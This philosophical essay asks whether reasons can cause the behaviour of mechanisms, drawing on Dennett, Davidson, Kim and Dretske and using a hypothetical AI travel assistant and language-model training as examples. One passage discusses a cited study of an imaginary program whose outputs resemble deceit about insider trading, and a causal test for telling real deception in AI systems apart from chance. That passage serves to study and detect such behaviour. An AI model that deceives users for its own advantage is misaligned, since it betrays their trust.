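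In Dennett's example, someone asks whether a desk calculator will give 108 as the product of 18 and 6. Dennett does the multiplication on paper and says yes. The questioner agrees that it should, but says his wife designed it and she is no mathematician. Knowing the right answer no longer helps, so Dennett has to study her blueprints. If the calculator had been dropped, even the blueprints wouldn't be enough. At each stage Dennett gives up an assumption because the questioner wants to know whether it holds. He doesn't assume instead that the calculator multiplies wrongly. If the wiring turns out to guarantee that 108 appears, 108 is still the right answer.

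Popper had made much the same point about logic, using the example of a computing machine. But being right is a low standard, since a calculator with its display stuck on 108 would also be right when asked for 18 times 6. A working calculator would also have shown 114 if asked for 19 times 6. The physical account of the working calculator explains why its answer varies with the question, unlike the physical account of the stuck one.

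### MacIntyre's argument and the digger wasp

Alasdair MacIntyre argued in "Determinism" (1957) that rational behaviour can't have the kind of cause that a physiologist looks for. He counts behaviour as rational if and only if someone can influence or inhibit it by raising a logically relevant consideration. If a new argument was both necessary and sufficient to change a man's mind, MacIntyre says, then nothing else was sufficient on that occasion, so neither the state of his glands nor any other prior cause determined what he did. On this view, physiology might explain more and more irrational behaviour without ever explaining rational behaviour.

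In the case of the cancelled train, the notice could be necessary and sufficient for the passenger to walk to the bus stop, and a state of her brain could still be sufficient as well. The notice is sufficient only if her brain enables her to read it and she wants to get somewhere. Once she has read it, the state of her brain may well be sufficient for what she does next. Both can be sufficient because they belong to one causal chain. In a row of ten dominoes, the push on the first and the fall of the ninth are each enough, given the rest of the row, to bring down the tenth.

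MacIntyre's conclusion is also narrower than it sounds, because he says only that rational behaviour isn't the effect of sufficient conditions "operating independently of the agent's deliberation". Dennett objects that MacIntyre's argument doesn't justify this phrase and that his case is weaker without it. With the phrase included, a mechanist can agree with MacIntyre, because a full account of the passenger's brain would include her deliberation.

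In *Tropism and Equivocation*, Strander also faults MacIntyre for using "determine" in two senses. Whether behaviour counts as rational depends only on whether relevant considerations can affect it, and in that sense nothing else determines that it is rational. It doesn't follow that nothing else causes the behaviour. Strander compares this to a game in which a good roll of two dice is one that scores more than seven. Only the score determines whether a roll is good, but chance still determines how the dice fall.

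Dennett takes MacIntyre to fear that a system whose behaviour has sufficient causes is too rigid to be rational. He answers with Dean Wooldridge's account of the digger wasp *Sphex*. The wasp paralyses a cricket with her sting, drags it to the edge of her burrow, leaves it there while she inspects the inside, and then pulls it in as food for her grubs. The routine looks thoughtful, but if somebody moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the edge and inspects the burrow again. In Wooldridge's account this once happened forty times in a row, and the wasp never pulled the cricket straight in. Real wasps are less consistent. Fred Keijzer, who traced the story back to the naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre in *The Sphex Story* (2013), points out that Fabre also found wasps that skipped the inspection after two or three rounds.

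Engineers could improve the wasp by adding a routine for moved crickets, then one for blocked burrows. Dennett argues that they could never finish, because there will always be circumstances that a finite mechanism doesn't handle well. If people are finite mechanisms, the same is true of them, but this shows only that they are imperfectly rational, which nobody doubted. In Strander's reconstruction of the wasp argument, Dennett has to deny the premise that a system isn't rational if some relevant considerations fail to affect it. Strander doubts that MacIntyre held this premise, because MacIntyre requires only that "some" relevant consideration be able to affect the behaviour, which most naturally means at least one.

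On Strander's reading, Dennett denies only one premise of the larger argument, the displacement thesis that a mechanistic explanation excludes an explanation by reasons. He accepts that mechanisms can explain human movements and that holding people responsible requires explaining what they do by their reasons.

He still has to explain why the wasp's routine and the lesion seem so damaging, and his answer is that they are simple. A short mechanical explanation, such as that of a knee jerk, leaves no room for the behaviour to have been an action. But if a physiologist produced twenty volumes of fine print describing how a man's behaviour works, calling the man "merely" mechanical would have little force. This seems right, though the number of volumes can't be what matters. To be accurate, they would have to explain why he takes the bus when there is no train, goes back for an umbrella if it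 rains and cancels the trip if his daughter is ill. A description of the wasp is short because the wasp adjusts to its circumstances much less.

### Reasoning with someone and managing them

P. F. Strawson, in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), draws a similar line between two attitudes people take towards each other. Someone with a participant attitude is open to gratitude, resentment, forgiveness and quarrels, while someone with an objective attitude sees the other person as a thing to manage, cure or train. The objective attitude can include pity, fear and some kinds of love, but Strawson says that someone whose attitude towards a man is wholly objective "cannot reason with him" and can at most pretend to. On this account, persuasion belongs with the participant attitude.

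Strawson denies that a belief in determinism lies behind the objective attitude. People adopt it towards someone who is severely deranged because something, such as living in a world of fantasy, prevents him from taking part in ordinary relationships. They haven't concluded that his behaviour, unlike theirs, has sufficient causes. If determinism is true, it is true of everyone, so it can't be what sets him apart. Strawson adds that people couldn't keep up a wholly objective attitude towards everybody even if they had a theoretical reason to. Malcolm could fairly answer that this describes human habits and doesn't justify them. But Strawson's account shows that when people stop reasoning with someone, it is usually because of a particular incapacity, as with the man who couldn't say "father".

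Donald MacKay, who worked on the theory of information and the brain, had similar ideas. In *From Mechanism to Mind* (1953), he observed that machines with mind-like behaviour had given new prominence to the old problem of relating mental and physical descriptions of thought. In a 1962 paper, he distinguished the personal aspect of a system from its mechanical aspect and held that we decide which to deal with. In his view, once people deal with someone called Joe at the personal level, he has claims on them, and they may no longer tamper with his brain. Joe is one of them because of the kind of interaction he can sustain, whatever his brain is made of.

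Dennett thinks Strawson and MacKay both merge a decision about prediction with a decision about morality. A hunter who works out where a tiger will go by asking what a sensible tiger would do has adopted the intentional stance, but he can shoot the tiger without contradicting himself. Dennett suggests calling the further, moral step the personal stance. If he is right to separate the two stances, someone can show the travel assistant a notice and expect a sensible response without owing it anything or resenting its mistakes.

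*Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (Hooker and Kim, 2019) draws on Immanuel Kant's view that to think of ourselves as acting, we must take up a standpoint outside the world of cause and effect. Hooker and Kim define an action as behaviour that can be explained both by a mechanism and by the agent's reasons. A mosquito's bite isn't an action, because chemistry and biology explain it and nobody can sensibly credit the mosquito with deliberating. A hiccup isn't an action either, but holding your breath to stop the hiccups is, even if the neural explanation is complete. Hooker and Kim think a machine could also act in this sense, although they admit that having two standpoints may not fully settle the conflict between freedom and determinism.

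They require the reasons to be coherent and reasonable to attribute to the agent. They say the output of a robot's neural network is a cause of its behaviour, not a reason for it, so the robot must generate reasons as well. By that standard, a burst of nerve impulses is also only a cause, yet people still act. Generating reasons can't be enough either, since even the lucky travel assistant could produce a good one. Both explanations can be true because they belong to different standpoints, but that doesn't show that the explanation by reasons is true on any given occasion.

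### Whether successful prediction shows that reasons are at work

Dennett calls a chess computer an intentional system because people can predict what it does by assuming that it responds to reasons. He doesn't quite claim that any system people can predict this way does respond to reasons. He says that doubts about whether the computer "really" has beliefs are misplaced, since his definition of an intentional system doesn't require it to have them.

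A definition this broad also covers thermostats. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett (1993) describes how someone taking the intentional stance would explain why a thermostat closed its switch at noon: it perceived that the temperature was below 65 degrees, wanted it to be 65, and thought that closing the switch would achieve this. Many people find this silly, and Bennett thinks they have a point. He proposes a "unity condition", which allows talk of beliefs and wants only where it brings together episodes that have nothing simpler in common.

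Bennett imagines a sea creature that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it picks up a certain chemical in the water. One stimulus produces one movement, so saying that the creature wants food adds nothing. Another animal gets food in many ways after many different sights and smells. These episodes have in common that the animal does something likely to get it food, and an observer who sees this can predict that it will go after a rabbit "somehow". Animals can meet this condition to different degrees, but thermostats don't meet it even minimally.

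Bennett's condition can also be applied to the travel assistant, but this takes more than one successful prediction. Someone might tell the assistant about the cancellation in English or Portuguese, show it a timetable with the 3 pm train crossed out, or mention that the only driver has called in sick. If it switches to the bus each time, the simplest description of what the messages share may be that they all imply there will be no train. If it switches only when "cancelled" appears near "train", the condition doesn't support saying more than that.

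Stephen Stich raised a different problem in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (1981). The intentional stance starts from an assumption of rationality, but people make mistakes. Suppose a boy selling lemonade at 12 cents a glass takes a quarter and gives 11 cents change instead of 13. He may have got the subtraction wrong, misremembered the price or misjudged the coins, and we ordinarily assume there is a fact about which mistake he made. Asking what a perfectly rational boy would do can't identify the mistake, because that boy would give 13 cents. Dennett had said that predicting lapses requires the design or physical stance. That seems inadequate as an account of persuasion, which depends heavily on finding out which mistake someone has made and then talking them out of it.

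Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a harder case, in which programmers write down every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour. When someone types a remark, their machine finds a stored conversation that starts with it and prints the next line. After each reply, it does the same with a stored conversation that matches the whole exchange so far. The machine would talk as sensibly as its programmers do, but Block says it has the intelligence of a toaster.

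A travel assistant that worked like this would pass every test in conversation. It would recommend the bus whenever a message implied that there was no train and keep recommending the train when a message implied that there was one, so its behaviour would satisfy Bennett's condition. Yet it would only be matching text against a list. Because people chose every reply in advance, the complaint that a computer's rationality is borrowed applies to this machine, although it applies poorly to Deep Blue. A full description of the machine would also run to far more than twenty volumes, which confirms that needing a long description is not a sign of reasoning.

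Nobody could build a machine that looks up its replies in Block's list. If only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, a conversation of a hundred words would have 10^100 versions, and the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. So anything that holds open-ended conversations must produce its replies in a way that needs far less storage. Successful prediction across a wide range of topics is therefore decent evidence that something more than lookup is happening, though it is weak evidence for an assistant that answers forty standard questions about trains. A language model's billions of weights are far too few to hold Block's list, but they could still hold many crude shortcuts like the one about "cancelled" and "train".

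Dennett returned to the question of whether beliefs are real in "Real Patterns" (1991). He used the Game of Life, a grid of squares that are each on or off. At each tick, a square with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a square with exactly three will be on, and any other square will be off. One arrangement of five squares, the glider, reappears one square along the diagonal every four ticks. Anybody who knows the rule can predict the whole grid square by square without mentioning gliders, but someone who notices them can predict it much faster, with a small risk of error if something gets in the way. A large enough arrangement could run a chess program, and an observer could then predict what huge numbers of squares would do by working out the best move.

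Dennett holds that a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data than listing every item, even if that description gets some items wrong. Beliefs are patterns of this kind in what people do. This is a good answer to the claim that the intentional stance is only a convenient fiction, because whether a shorter description exists doesn't depend on convenience. It also counts against displacement, since the rule for single squares in Conway's Game of Life explains everything on the grid, and it is still true that a glider moved. But it doesn't answer Block. His machine's conversation would contain the same pattern as a real person's, and someone would have to look inside to find out where the pattern came from.

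### Williamson's defence of displacement

*Mechanism and Rationality* (Williamson, 1988) gives a more careful version of the thesis than Malcolm's. Williamson grants that when a man in a restaurant raises his arm to call the waiter, nerve impulses and muscle contractions explain why the arm went up, and that he still raised it to call the waiter. Williamson thinks a mechanistic explanation rules out the man's reasons only if it is "complete", meaning that it traces the movement back to causes outside him. He compares two meters. Wind pressure moves the needle on one, so events outside the meter completely explain its reading. The other contains a radioactive substance and a Geiger counter, and because the decay is random, nothing outside the meter explains why the needle moves when it does. Williamson holds that a complete explanation of the first kind would bypass the man and leave his reasons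 with no part in raising his arm.

He is unimpressed by Dennett's twenty volumes. If one line about an epileptic discharge shows that a man didn't really raise his arm, he can't see why more pages about neurons would show that the man did. He would be right if the extra pages only added detail to the same story. But the discharge would have lifted the arm even with no waiter in the room. In the ordinary case the arm would not have gone up without the waiter, and an accurate account would include that fact.

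It is also odd to object that a change traces back to outside causes when the subject is persuasion, because persuasion requires an outside cause. If nothing outside the passenger explained her change of plan, the notice wouldn't have persuaded her. The meter that responds to the wind is a better model of someone who learns from evidence than the random one, whose readings give its owner no information about the weather. Williamson partly allows for this in a footnote, where he says that perhaps the explanation need only include the agent somewhere. A causal chain that includes the passenger reading the notice and thinking about it seems to meet that condition.

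His argument about rival explanations is harder to dismiss. Borrowing from the philosopher Richard Swinburne, he argues that one event can't have two full explanations that are unrelated to each other. Suppose that a man's neural state and his reasons are each necessary and sufficient for raising his arm, and that neither explains the other. Without the reasons, the neural state would still be there and the arm would still go up, so the reasons weren't necessary after all. Two full explanations can coexist if they are related, as when Newton's laws explain why the planets obey Kepler's. So anyone who accepts both reasons and mechanisms has to say how they are connected. Saying that they belong to different ways of talking isn't enough, and Dennett's stances don't supply the connection by themselves.

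Williamson also thinks that Dennett reconciles mechanism with the wrong kind of rationality. A person snatching a hand off a hot stove and an experienced driver changing gear both act sensibly without thinking. Williamson calls this "designed" rationality and grants that it is compatible with mechanism. The man in the restaurant shows "enacted" rationality if he wants the waiter's attention, believes that raising his arm will get it, sees how the desire and belief fit together, and acts because he sees it. He might have had both without connecting them. Williamson quotes Michael Levin, who says that calling someone afraid of snakes describes how that person actually is, regardless of which way of thinking about them makes prediction easiest. Puttergill (1997), in *Dennett's Compatibilism Considered*, similarly argues that Dennett's stance is too thin to support the judgements of responsibility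 that people actually make.

Having reasons is different from connecting them, and being able to predict a system doesn't establish that it connects them. But Williamson also makes consciousness part of enacted rationality, which needs its own argument. He recognises that a mechanist could answer him by showing that seeing the connection is itself a series of physical events. He doubts this would work, because he thinks the seeing would then have no influence on whether the arm goes up.

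## Whether reasons do any causal work in a physical system

Two explanations of the same event can both be true even if only one of them names a cause. An explanation by reasons might correctly show why it was sensible for the passenger to walk to the bus stop, even though the nerve cells in her brain alone caused her to walk there. Premise 2 would then still stand, because reasons would make sense of changes of mind without causing them.

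### Having a reason and acting on it

*Reasons, actions, and the will* recounts that many philosophers in the middle of the twentieth century were convinced that reasons couldn't be causes. In their view, even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" did not cite the decision as a cause of the kneeling. Donald Davidson did most to change this view with his 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", which opens his collection *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001).

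On Davidson's account, someone who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude towards acts of a certain kind and believes that this act is of that kind. A traveller who turns left at a fork wants to get to Katmandu and thinks the left-hand road goes there. But she could want and believe these things and still turn left only because a dog is blocking the other road. Her wish to reach Katmandu would then be a reason she had for turning left, but not why she did it. Davidson argued that the reason someone acts on must cause the act, and he challenged anyone who disagreed to identify another connection that would distinguish the two cases.

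Davidson's opponents thought that a reason explains an act by redescribing it. In A. I. Melden's example, we understand why a driver raises his arm once we learn that he is signalling a turn. Davidson agreed that redescribing something can explain it, but pointed out that a redescription may itself name a cause, as when we call an injury a burn. The driver might also know that he ought to signal and yet raise his arm only to wave to somebody. He would then have a reason to raise it that doesn't explain why he did.

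As with the lucky travel assistant, a machine's behaviour can fit a reason that played no part in causing it. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes an imaginary program that tosses two coins. The first determines whether it says it will trade on inside information, and the second whether it says it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time it says it will trade and won't admit it, which looks like deceit with an obvious motive. But the coins are independent, so the advantage of hiding the trade has no influence on what the program says. Shkolnikov suggests checking whether a system favours a falsehood more when the falsehood would benefit it, which is the sort of causal test that Davidson's argument calls for.

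Davidson later recognised that a person doesn't act for a reason just because the reason causes the act. He imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight and the danger. The climber realises that he could let go, and the thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief cause the other man's fall, and they would also make sense of dropping him, but the climber didn't drop him for that reason. So the reason has to cause the act in the right way, and Davidson despaired of saying exactly what that way is.

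Some philosophers still resist the causal view. Scott Sehon holds that explanations of action cite goals, not causes. He holds that when Joan goes to the kitchen to get a glass of wine, we identify her goal by asking what she would have done in other circumstances, such as if the kitchen had contained no wine. Stoutland, in *Common sense psychology and scientific explanation*, objects that plenty of intentional action has no further goal, as when he waves to a friend because the friend has waved to him. Stoutland used to deny that reasons are causes, but he now says they often are, in a wider sense of "cause" that doesn't require a general law connecting the reason with the act.

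Hornsby (2000), in *Personal and Sub-Personal*, thinks it is misconceived to ask how the mind can make a difference to what people do. If you get on a bus because you think it goes to Westminster, we already know what difference your thinking made, since you would have boarded another bus if you had thought otherwise. She relies on Dennett's 1969 distinction between explaining what a person does and explaining what happens in their brain. Molecular theory can re-explain what the laws of pressure and temperature explain about a gas, but Hornsby denies that facts about nerve cells could re-explain why it made sense to board that bus.

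Sehon and Hornsby both rely on claims about what someone would have done if they had wanted or thought something else. Several leading theories of causation are built from such claims, so their disagreement with Davidson is smaller than it looks. Hornsby's approach also gives little help with the travel assistant, because her level of explanation is for persons. Anyone who doubts that the assistant responds to reasons will also doubt that this level applies to it.

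### Kim's exclusion argument

Davidson thought that each mental event is also a physical event, so a belief that causes someone to board a bus is also an event in the brain. This leaves open whether the event's being a belief makes any difference to what the person does. A brick made in Hoboken may break a window, but where it was made has nothing to do with the breaking. *It Is What You Think* quotes this comparison from the philosopher Fred Dretske, who worried that our beliefs might cause what we do while their being beliefs was just as irrelevant.

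The philosopher of mind Jaegwon Kim developed the best-known argument that makes this worry precise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* calls it the leading objection to nonreductive physicalism, the view that physical properties realise mental ones without being identical to them. In outline, the argument goes as follows.

1. Every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause.
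2. Physical effects don't systematically have two separate sufficient causes.
3. Physical properties realise mental properties, but the mental properties are distinct from them.
4. So mental properties cause no physical effects.

The first premise means that anyone tracing the causes of a physical event never has to look outside the physical world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) treats this as a substantive claim about the universe, not a matter of definition. Supporters of the premise point out that physicists have never needed a separate mental event to fill a gap in their explanations. The second premise allows that two marksmen might occasionally hit the same man at once, but it would be an extraordinary coincidence if every step anyone took had two independent causes, each sufficient on its own.

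The third premise rests on the idea that different brain states could make up the same belief on different occasions, so the belief can't be identical to any one of them. The passenger's brain state is enough to get her to the bus stop, and her belief that there is no train is distinct from that state. The belief could then only be a second sufficient cause of her going there, which the second premise rules out.

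Kim offered the argument as a case for reducing the mental to the physical, not for accepting its conclusion. As *What's Wrong With Nonreductive Physicalism?* (2023) explains, he held that there are mental causes and inferred that mental properties must not be distinct from physical ones. A sceptic about reasons can reach the argument's conclusion only by keeping the third premise, which Kim rejected.

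Others have given up one of the first two. The Stanford entry reports that Lynne Rudder Baker would rather drop the first than abandon the everyday and scientific explanations it threatens. Dropping it doesn't help with a program, because an engineer could in principle trace every step through the circuits. Eugene Mills defends double causation, but his defence requires that the belief would have got the passenger to the bus stop even without the physical cause. List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, point out that the comparison with marksmen fails here. We can ask whether the man would have died if one marksman had missed, but we can't usefully ask what the passenger would have done if her brain had been in exactly the same state without the belief which that state constitutes.

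A common objection to Kim's argument is that it would prove too much. The behaviour of the particles is sufficient for everything that happens when salt dissolves in water, so by the same reasoning solubility would never cause anything. A line in a program that offers the bus whenever there is no train could run on many kinds of chip, each with its own pattern of voltages, and that line would never cause anything to appear on a screen either. Chemists and programmers would be as mistaken about causes as psychologists, and only fundamental physics would describe real ones.

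Kim answered this in *Mind in a Physical World* (1998). Part of his answer is that large things have causal powers that their parts lack. A ten-kilogram table can do things that none of its atoms can do, and its mass doesn't compete with theirs as a cause. A property competes only with whatever realises it in the same thing. The rest of his answer is that scientists can often reduce a property by defining it through what it does and then finding what does it. A gene is whatever passes on inherited traits, and DNA turns out to do this, so the gene has all the causal powers of the DNA. Likewise, a step in a program is whatever takes the machine from one condition to the next, and in a given chip a pattern of voltages does that.

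This defends chemistry and computing well, but it leaves anyone who doubts that programs can be persuaded with very little argument. Kim thought that beliefs and desires could be reduced in the same way, though he made an exception for the felt qualities of experience. If the state in which the assistant treats the train as cancelled is identical to a pattern of voltages, that state causes whatever the pattern causes. The sceptic would have to explain why this method fails for programs, which seem to suit it better than anything else.

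Kim's solution has a drawback. If a belief is one physical property in one brain and a different one in another, then ten passengers who read the notice and walk to the bus stop may share no single property that explains why they all did so. Most people would say they obviously share one, since they all believe that the train isn't running.

### Testing the content and the exact state

James Woodward and other "interventionists" have a different idea of what a cause is. On their account, X causes Y if some intervention on X, with the background held fixed, changes Y. In a medical trial, for example, researchers give one group a drug, keep everything else as similar as they can, and see whether recovery rates differ.

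Changing a belief might change what a person does, but so might changing the brain state that realises it, so this test alone can't tell us which is the cause. Stephen Yablo gives the example of a pigeon that has learned to peck only at red things and pecks at a crimson target. The crimson was enough to make it peck, but naming crimson as the cause would wrongly suggest that the pigeon would have ignored a scarlet target. Red is "proportional" to the pecking, meaning that it includes what mattered and leaves out what didn't.

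List and Menzies turn this into a test with two conditions. A factor makes the difference to an effect if the effect occurs in every relevantly similar situation where the factor is present, and in none where it is absent. In their example, a drug cures an illness at any dose of 150 mg or more, and at no smaller dose. Giving at least 150 mg meets both conditions. Giving more than 50 mg fails the first, because 100 mg isn't enough, and giving exactly 150 mg fails the second, because 200 mg also works.

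They apply the test to an experiment that Woodward had discussed. Richard Andersen and his colleagues at Caltech recorded single nerve cells in a region of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach for things. A program used the firing rates to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, with 67.5% accuracy, where guessing would give 12.5%. Cells can fire in many sequences and still have the same average rate, so many detailed patterns can realise one intention. If a monkey's cells hadn't fired in the exact pattern they did, they would presumably have fired in another that realised the same intention, and the monkey would have reached for the same target.

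Suppose a simplified travel assistant can be in any of 100 internal states when it answers. Forty of them realise the content "the train is cancelled", and all forty yield the answer "bus". The other sixty yield "train". The assistant has just read the notice and is in state 17, one of the forty.

| Condition of the assistant | States that yield "bus" | States that yield "train" |
|---|---:|---:|
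| The content is present | 40 | 0 |
| The content is absent | 0 | 60 |
| It is in state 17 | 1 | 0 |
| It is in any other state | 39 | 60 |

The content meets both conditions, because removing it changes the answer every time. State 17 meets only the first, because the assistant would still answer "bus" if it were moved to any of 39 of the other 99 states. A smaller disturbance that left the content intact would never change the answer.

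The exact state still counts as a cause on the bare interventionist definition, since moving from state 17 to one of the sixty would change the answer. But it includes much irrelevant detail. If all 100 states are equally likely, specifying one takes log₂ 100, or about 6.64 bits. Specifying whether the content is present takes only about 0.97 bits, and that completely determines the answer. The other 5.67 bits distinguish between states that lead to the same recommendation.

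Suppose instead that only state 17 had yielded "bus", and the other 39 states with the same content had yielded "train". Then the exact state would have made the difference, and the content would not. List and Menzies conclude that we cannot work out in advance, from any general principle, whether a higher-level property or its realiser makes the difference. On their account, a higher-level cause excludes a lower-level one when the effect would still have occurred after a small change in how the higher-level property was realised. So we have to test a particular language model to find out whether the content of the notice makes a difference in it.

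A defender of exclusion will reply that all this concerns states the assistant was not in. On this occasion it was in state 17, and the voltages in state 17 drove the display. Kim says he means causation as "generation, or effective production", which is a stronger relation than dependence. List and Menzies answer that nobody has explained what production is. If it only means being sufficient for an effect, then a man who takes a contraceptive pill prevents his own pregnancy, even though he could not have become pregnant anyway.

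That rules out sufficiency, but a defender could instead say that production is a physical process in which energy passes from one event to the next. In this sense, the exact state produces the answer, while the content, considered separately, produces nothing. But persuasion doesn't seem to need production in this sense. Someone who asks whether the notice persuaded the passenger wants to know whether its content made the difference to where she went, not where the energy came from. If premise 3 of the original argument means that persuasion requires reasons to supply the energy, there is little to support it.

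List and Menzies's account is more open to objection over which situations count as relevantly similar. If every state close to state 17 were one of the sixty, then state 17 would also meet both conditions, and both it and the content would make the difference. Jäger's *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation* raises two objections to their account and questions whether it refutes exclusion for causes that make a difference. But his alternative theory develops Yablo's work, so he isn't returning to the view that only the most detailed physical cause counts.

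### Symbols and their shapes

The defender could also accept the table and relabel it. On this view, being in one of forty physical states makes the difference, and calling those states "the train is cancelled" adds nothing. The objection is especially natural for computers, because engineers build them to process symbols regardless of what the symbols mean.

Haugeland (1981), in *Semantic engines*, compares computers to games. A formal system consists of tokens, a starting position and rules about which moves are allowed. One of his examples is peg solitaire, in which a player jumps pegs over one another until a single peg remains in the centre. Another is a game with two baskets and thirty-three dominoes, each marked with a letter and a numeral, in which a move transfers three dominoes in sequence to the opposite baskets. The two games look nothing alike, but each domino corresponds to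 a hole in the board, and every move in one game matches a move in the other. Marbles could replace the pegs, and so could helicopters on a big enough board. A computer is a formal system that makes its own moves, and the meanings of its tokens are not part of the system.

The Open University's *Interpreted automatic formal systems* notes that chess pieces stand for nothing outside the game, whereas the tokens in some other systems stand for things in the world. A machine can handle even these tokens purely by their shape and still get from truths to truths, which is how Popper's computing machine could obey physics and logic at once. Suppose a machine starts with three lines:

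1. C → N
2. N → B
3. C

The machine does nothing except apply one rule. If one line is a letter, an arrow and a second letter, and another line is the first letter alone, it writes the second letter on a new line. It compares line 3 with the start of line 1, finds the same shape and writes "N" as line 4. Then it compares line 4 with the start of line 2, finds the same shape and writes "B" as line 5.

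Let C mean that the operator has cancelled the 3 pm train, N that no train will get the user there by evening, and B that the user needs the bus. The arrow means "if … then", and a line with an arrow is false only when the part before the arrow is true and the part after it is false. So whenever "C → N" and "C" are both true, "N" must be true, and the same goes for the next step. The machine only compared shapes, but if the first three lines are true, line 5 is true too.

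The philosopher Jerry Fodor compared the shape of a symbol to the shape of a key, which determines the locks it opens. If the designers choose the rules well, a symbol's shape leads the machine to exactly the conclusions its meaning supports. Haugeland's slogan for this was that if you take care of the syntax, "the semantics will take care of itself".

Fodor and Haugeland explain how a mechanism can respect meaning, but the meaning might still have no effect on what the mechanism does. A machine that writes "B" whenever it is given "C" and "C → B" will do so whether C is about a train or about a shop running out of milk, just as a brick from Hoboken would break a window equally well if it had come from Cleveland. A language model's arithmetic is no more sensitive to what the symbols are about than that rule is, and the model lacks even the rule's guarantee that true premises lead to true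 conclusions.

The meanings do help to explain why the machine has this rule. A designer could instead have made it write "C" whenever it found "C → N" and "N". That rule would be just as easy to build, but it would lead to mistakes, because a flood on the line could also stop any train from getting the user there. A designer picks the first rule because it preserves truth, and it preserves truth because of what the arrow means.

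### How learning can give meaning a role

Dretske built a theory of reasons around explanations of this kind. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* quotes his remark that a soprano's high notes "may shatter glass, but their meaning is irrelevant" to the shattering. The glass would have broken even if she had been singing nonsense. Dretske wanted to know how the fact that something has a meaning could explain what it does, and he thought we should immediately reject any theory on which meaning has no causal relevance.

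Dretske distinguished two kinds of cause. When the temperature in a room drops and the thermostat turns on the furnace, the drop is the "triggering cause". The "structuring cause" is whatever made the thermostat such that a drop in temperature turns on the furnace rather than, say, opening the garage door. Human behavior has both kinds of cause too. In Dretske's example, a duke stands up because the queen has come in. Her entry triggers a belief in him, but we can also ask why this belief makes him stand rather than do something else. Dretske held that when we explain behavior by reasons, we are always answering this second question.

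A thermostat's metal strip controls the furnace because an engineer knew that the strip bends with the temperature and wired it to the furnace for that reason. In an animal, learning can make this kind of connection without an engineer. Suppose a rat gets food whenever it presses a bar. Some state in its brain occurs when there is a bar in front of it, and because this state indicates a bar, pressing when the state occurs brings food. The food strengthens the connection between the state and the pressing, until the state causes the rat to press. The state's meaning, that a bar is present, explains why the state came to have this effect, but doesn't itself move the paw.

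This differs from the soprano case, because the meaning of her words did nothing to make the glass fragile. It also answers the proposal to relabel the forty states. If they lead to "bus" because they indicated cancelled trains while the assistant was learning, then a description of them that doesn't mention the trains is missing part of the explanation.

*Dretske and the causality of reasons* objects that Dretske confuses two meanings of "because". Dutch speakers can use *doordat* to say that a thermostat switched on because the room got colder, and *aangezien* to say that the duke stood up because the queen came in, but they can't swap the two words. Dutch thus marks a difference that English tends to hide, but this doesn't show that reasons aren't causes, since a language might well have a special word for one important kind of cause. Davidson also thought that reasons differ from other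 causes, in that they show what the agent saw in the act.

A more troubling objection is that Dretske explains the wrong thing. Once learning has set up the connection, the rat's brain state moves its paw by its physical properties alone, and what the state indicated last month makes no difference to how it works today. Dretske replies that behaviour is the whole process in which an inner state causes a movement, not just the movement itself. The rat's history of learning explains why this process exists, and so why seeing a bar makes the rat move its paw at all, even though a physiologist can explain any particular movement.

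### Whether training a network is learning of this kind

Training nudges each of a language model's weights in whichever direction would have reduced its error in predicting the next token. Suppose a pattern of activity in the model tends to occur after passages that report cancelled trains, and their writers often went on to mention buses. Raising the probability of "bus" when the pattern occurs then reduces the error, so training strengthens the weights that do this. If the pattern had instead occurred after passages about late parcels, training would not have connected it to "bus".

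This is much like what happens to the rat. What the pattern indicated helps explain why it now has its effect, and no engineer programmed that effect by hand. Engineers did choose the measure of error, but a psychologist also chooses when the rat gets food, and nobody thinks this prevents the rat from learning about the bar.

It is less clear whether the pattern indicated something about trains or only certain kinds of passage, since the model was trained only on text. The passages did depend on trains, because people mostly write that a train isn't running when it isn't. The passenger also learned of today's cancellation by reading a notice, though she has stood on platforms and the model hasn't.

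The shortcut of looking for "cancelled" near "train" is a more serious problem. If it predicts "bus" well enough in the training text, training may have selected the inner pattern because it indicates that those words are present. The pattern's meaning would then explain its effects, but the notice wouldn't have persuaded the assistant, because the pattern would be about the words rather than the train being cancelled. Researchers can know that a model has learned something without knowing what it learned, and they have to intervene on real models to find out.

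On Dretske's account, whether meaning explains what a system does also depends on the system's history. Suppose a computer fills in billions of weights at random and by chance gets exactly the weights of the trained assistant. The two systems would answer every message alike, but meaning would explain nothing the accidental system does, because it has no history of learning in which its states indicated anything. Many people will find this hard to accept, especially if they have just talked the accidental system out of recommending the train. They can keep the test of what makes a difference, which both systems would pass, and treat Dretske's account as an explanation of how such systems come about without such a coincidence.

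The rat also has a desire, which training on text doesn't obviously supply. For Dretske a reason combines a belief with a desire. The rat presses the bar only when it is hungry, and the food that strengthened the connection was something it wanted. A language model doesn't want a lower error, at least at the start of training, when its weights are random numbers. Training on text could therefore give the assistant something like the belief that there is no train without giving it any interest in whether the user arrives. Developers usually train such models further to be helpful, and this might produce a stable tendency to get users where they want to go. That tendency could function as a desire, though one the developers had picked.

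## Compatibilism and systems whose values were designed

If the travel assistant wants its users to get where they are going, that is because developers trained it to. People don't choose their earliest desires either, since genes, parents and circumstances supply them. If causal determinism is true, the laws of nature and the state of the world long before a person's birth settle everything that person will want or do. Compatibilists hold that people can have free will even if determinism is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) quotes an early version of this view from Thomas Hobbes, who thought a man was free if nothing stopped him from doing what he wanted.

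Hobbes's test is too easy to pass. A man having a psychotic hallucination may do what he wants with nothing in his way, yet he hardly seems free. Many later compatibilists ask instead whether the process that led to an action is sensitive to reasons. A determined system can have this sensitivity, because although it will do only one thing in its actual circumstances, it might have done something else if the reasons had been different. On this view rational control is one way of being caused, so finding the causes of a system's actions does not by itself show that the system lacks rational control.

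### How Fischer and Ravizza define responsiveness

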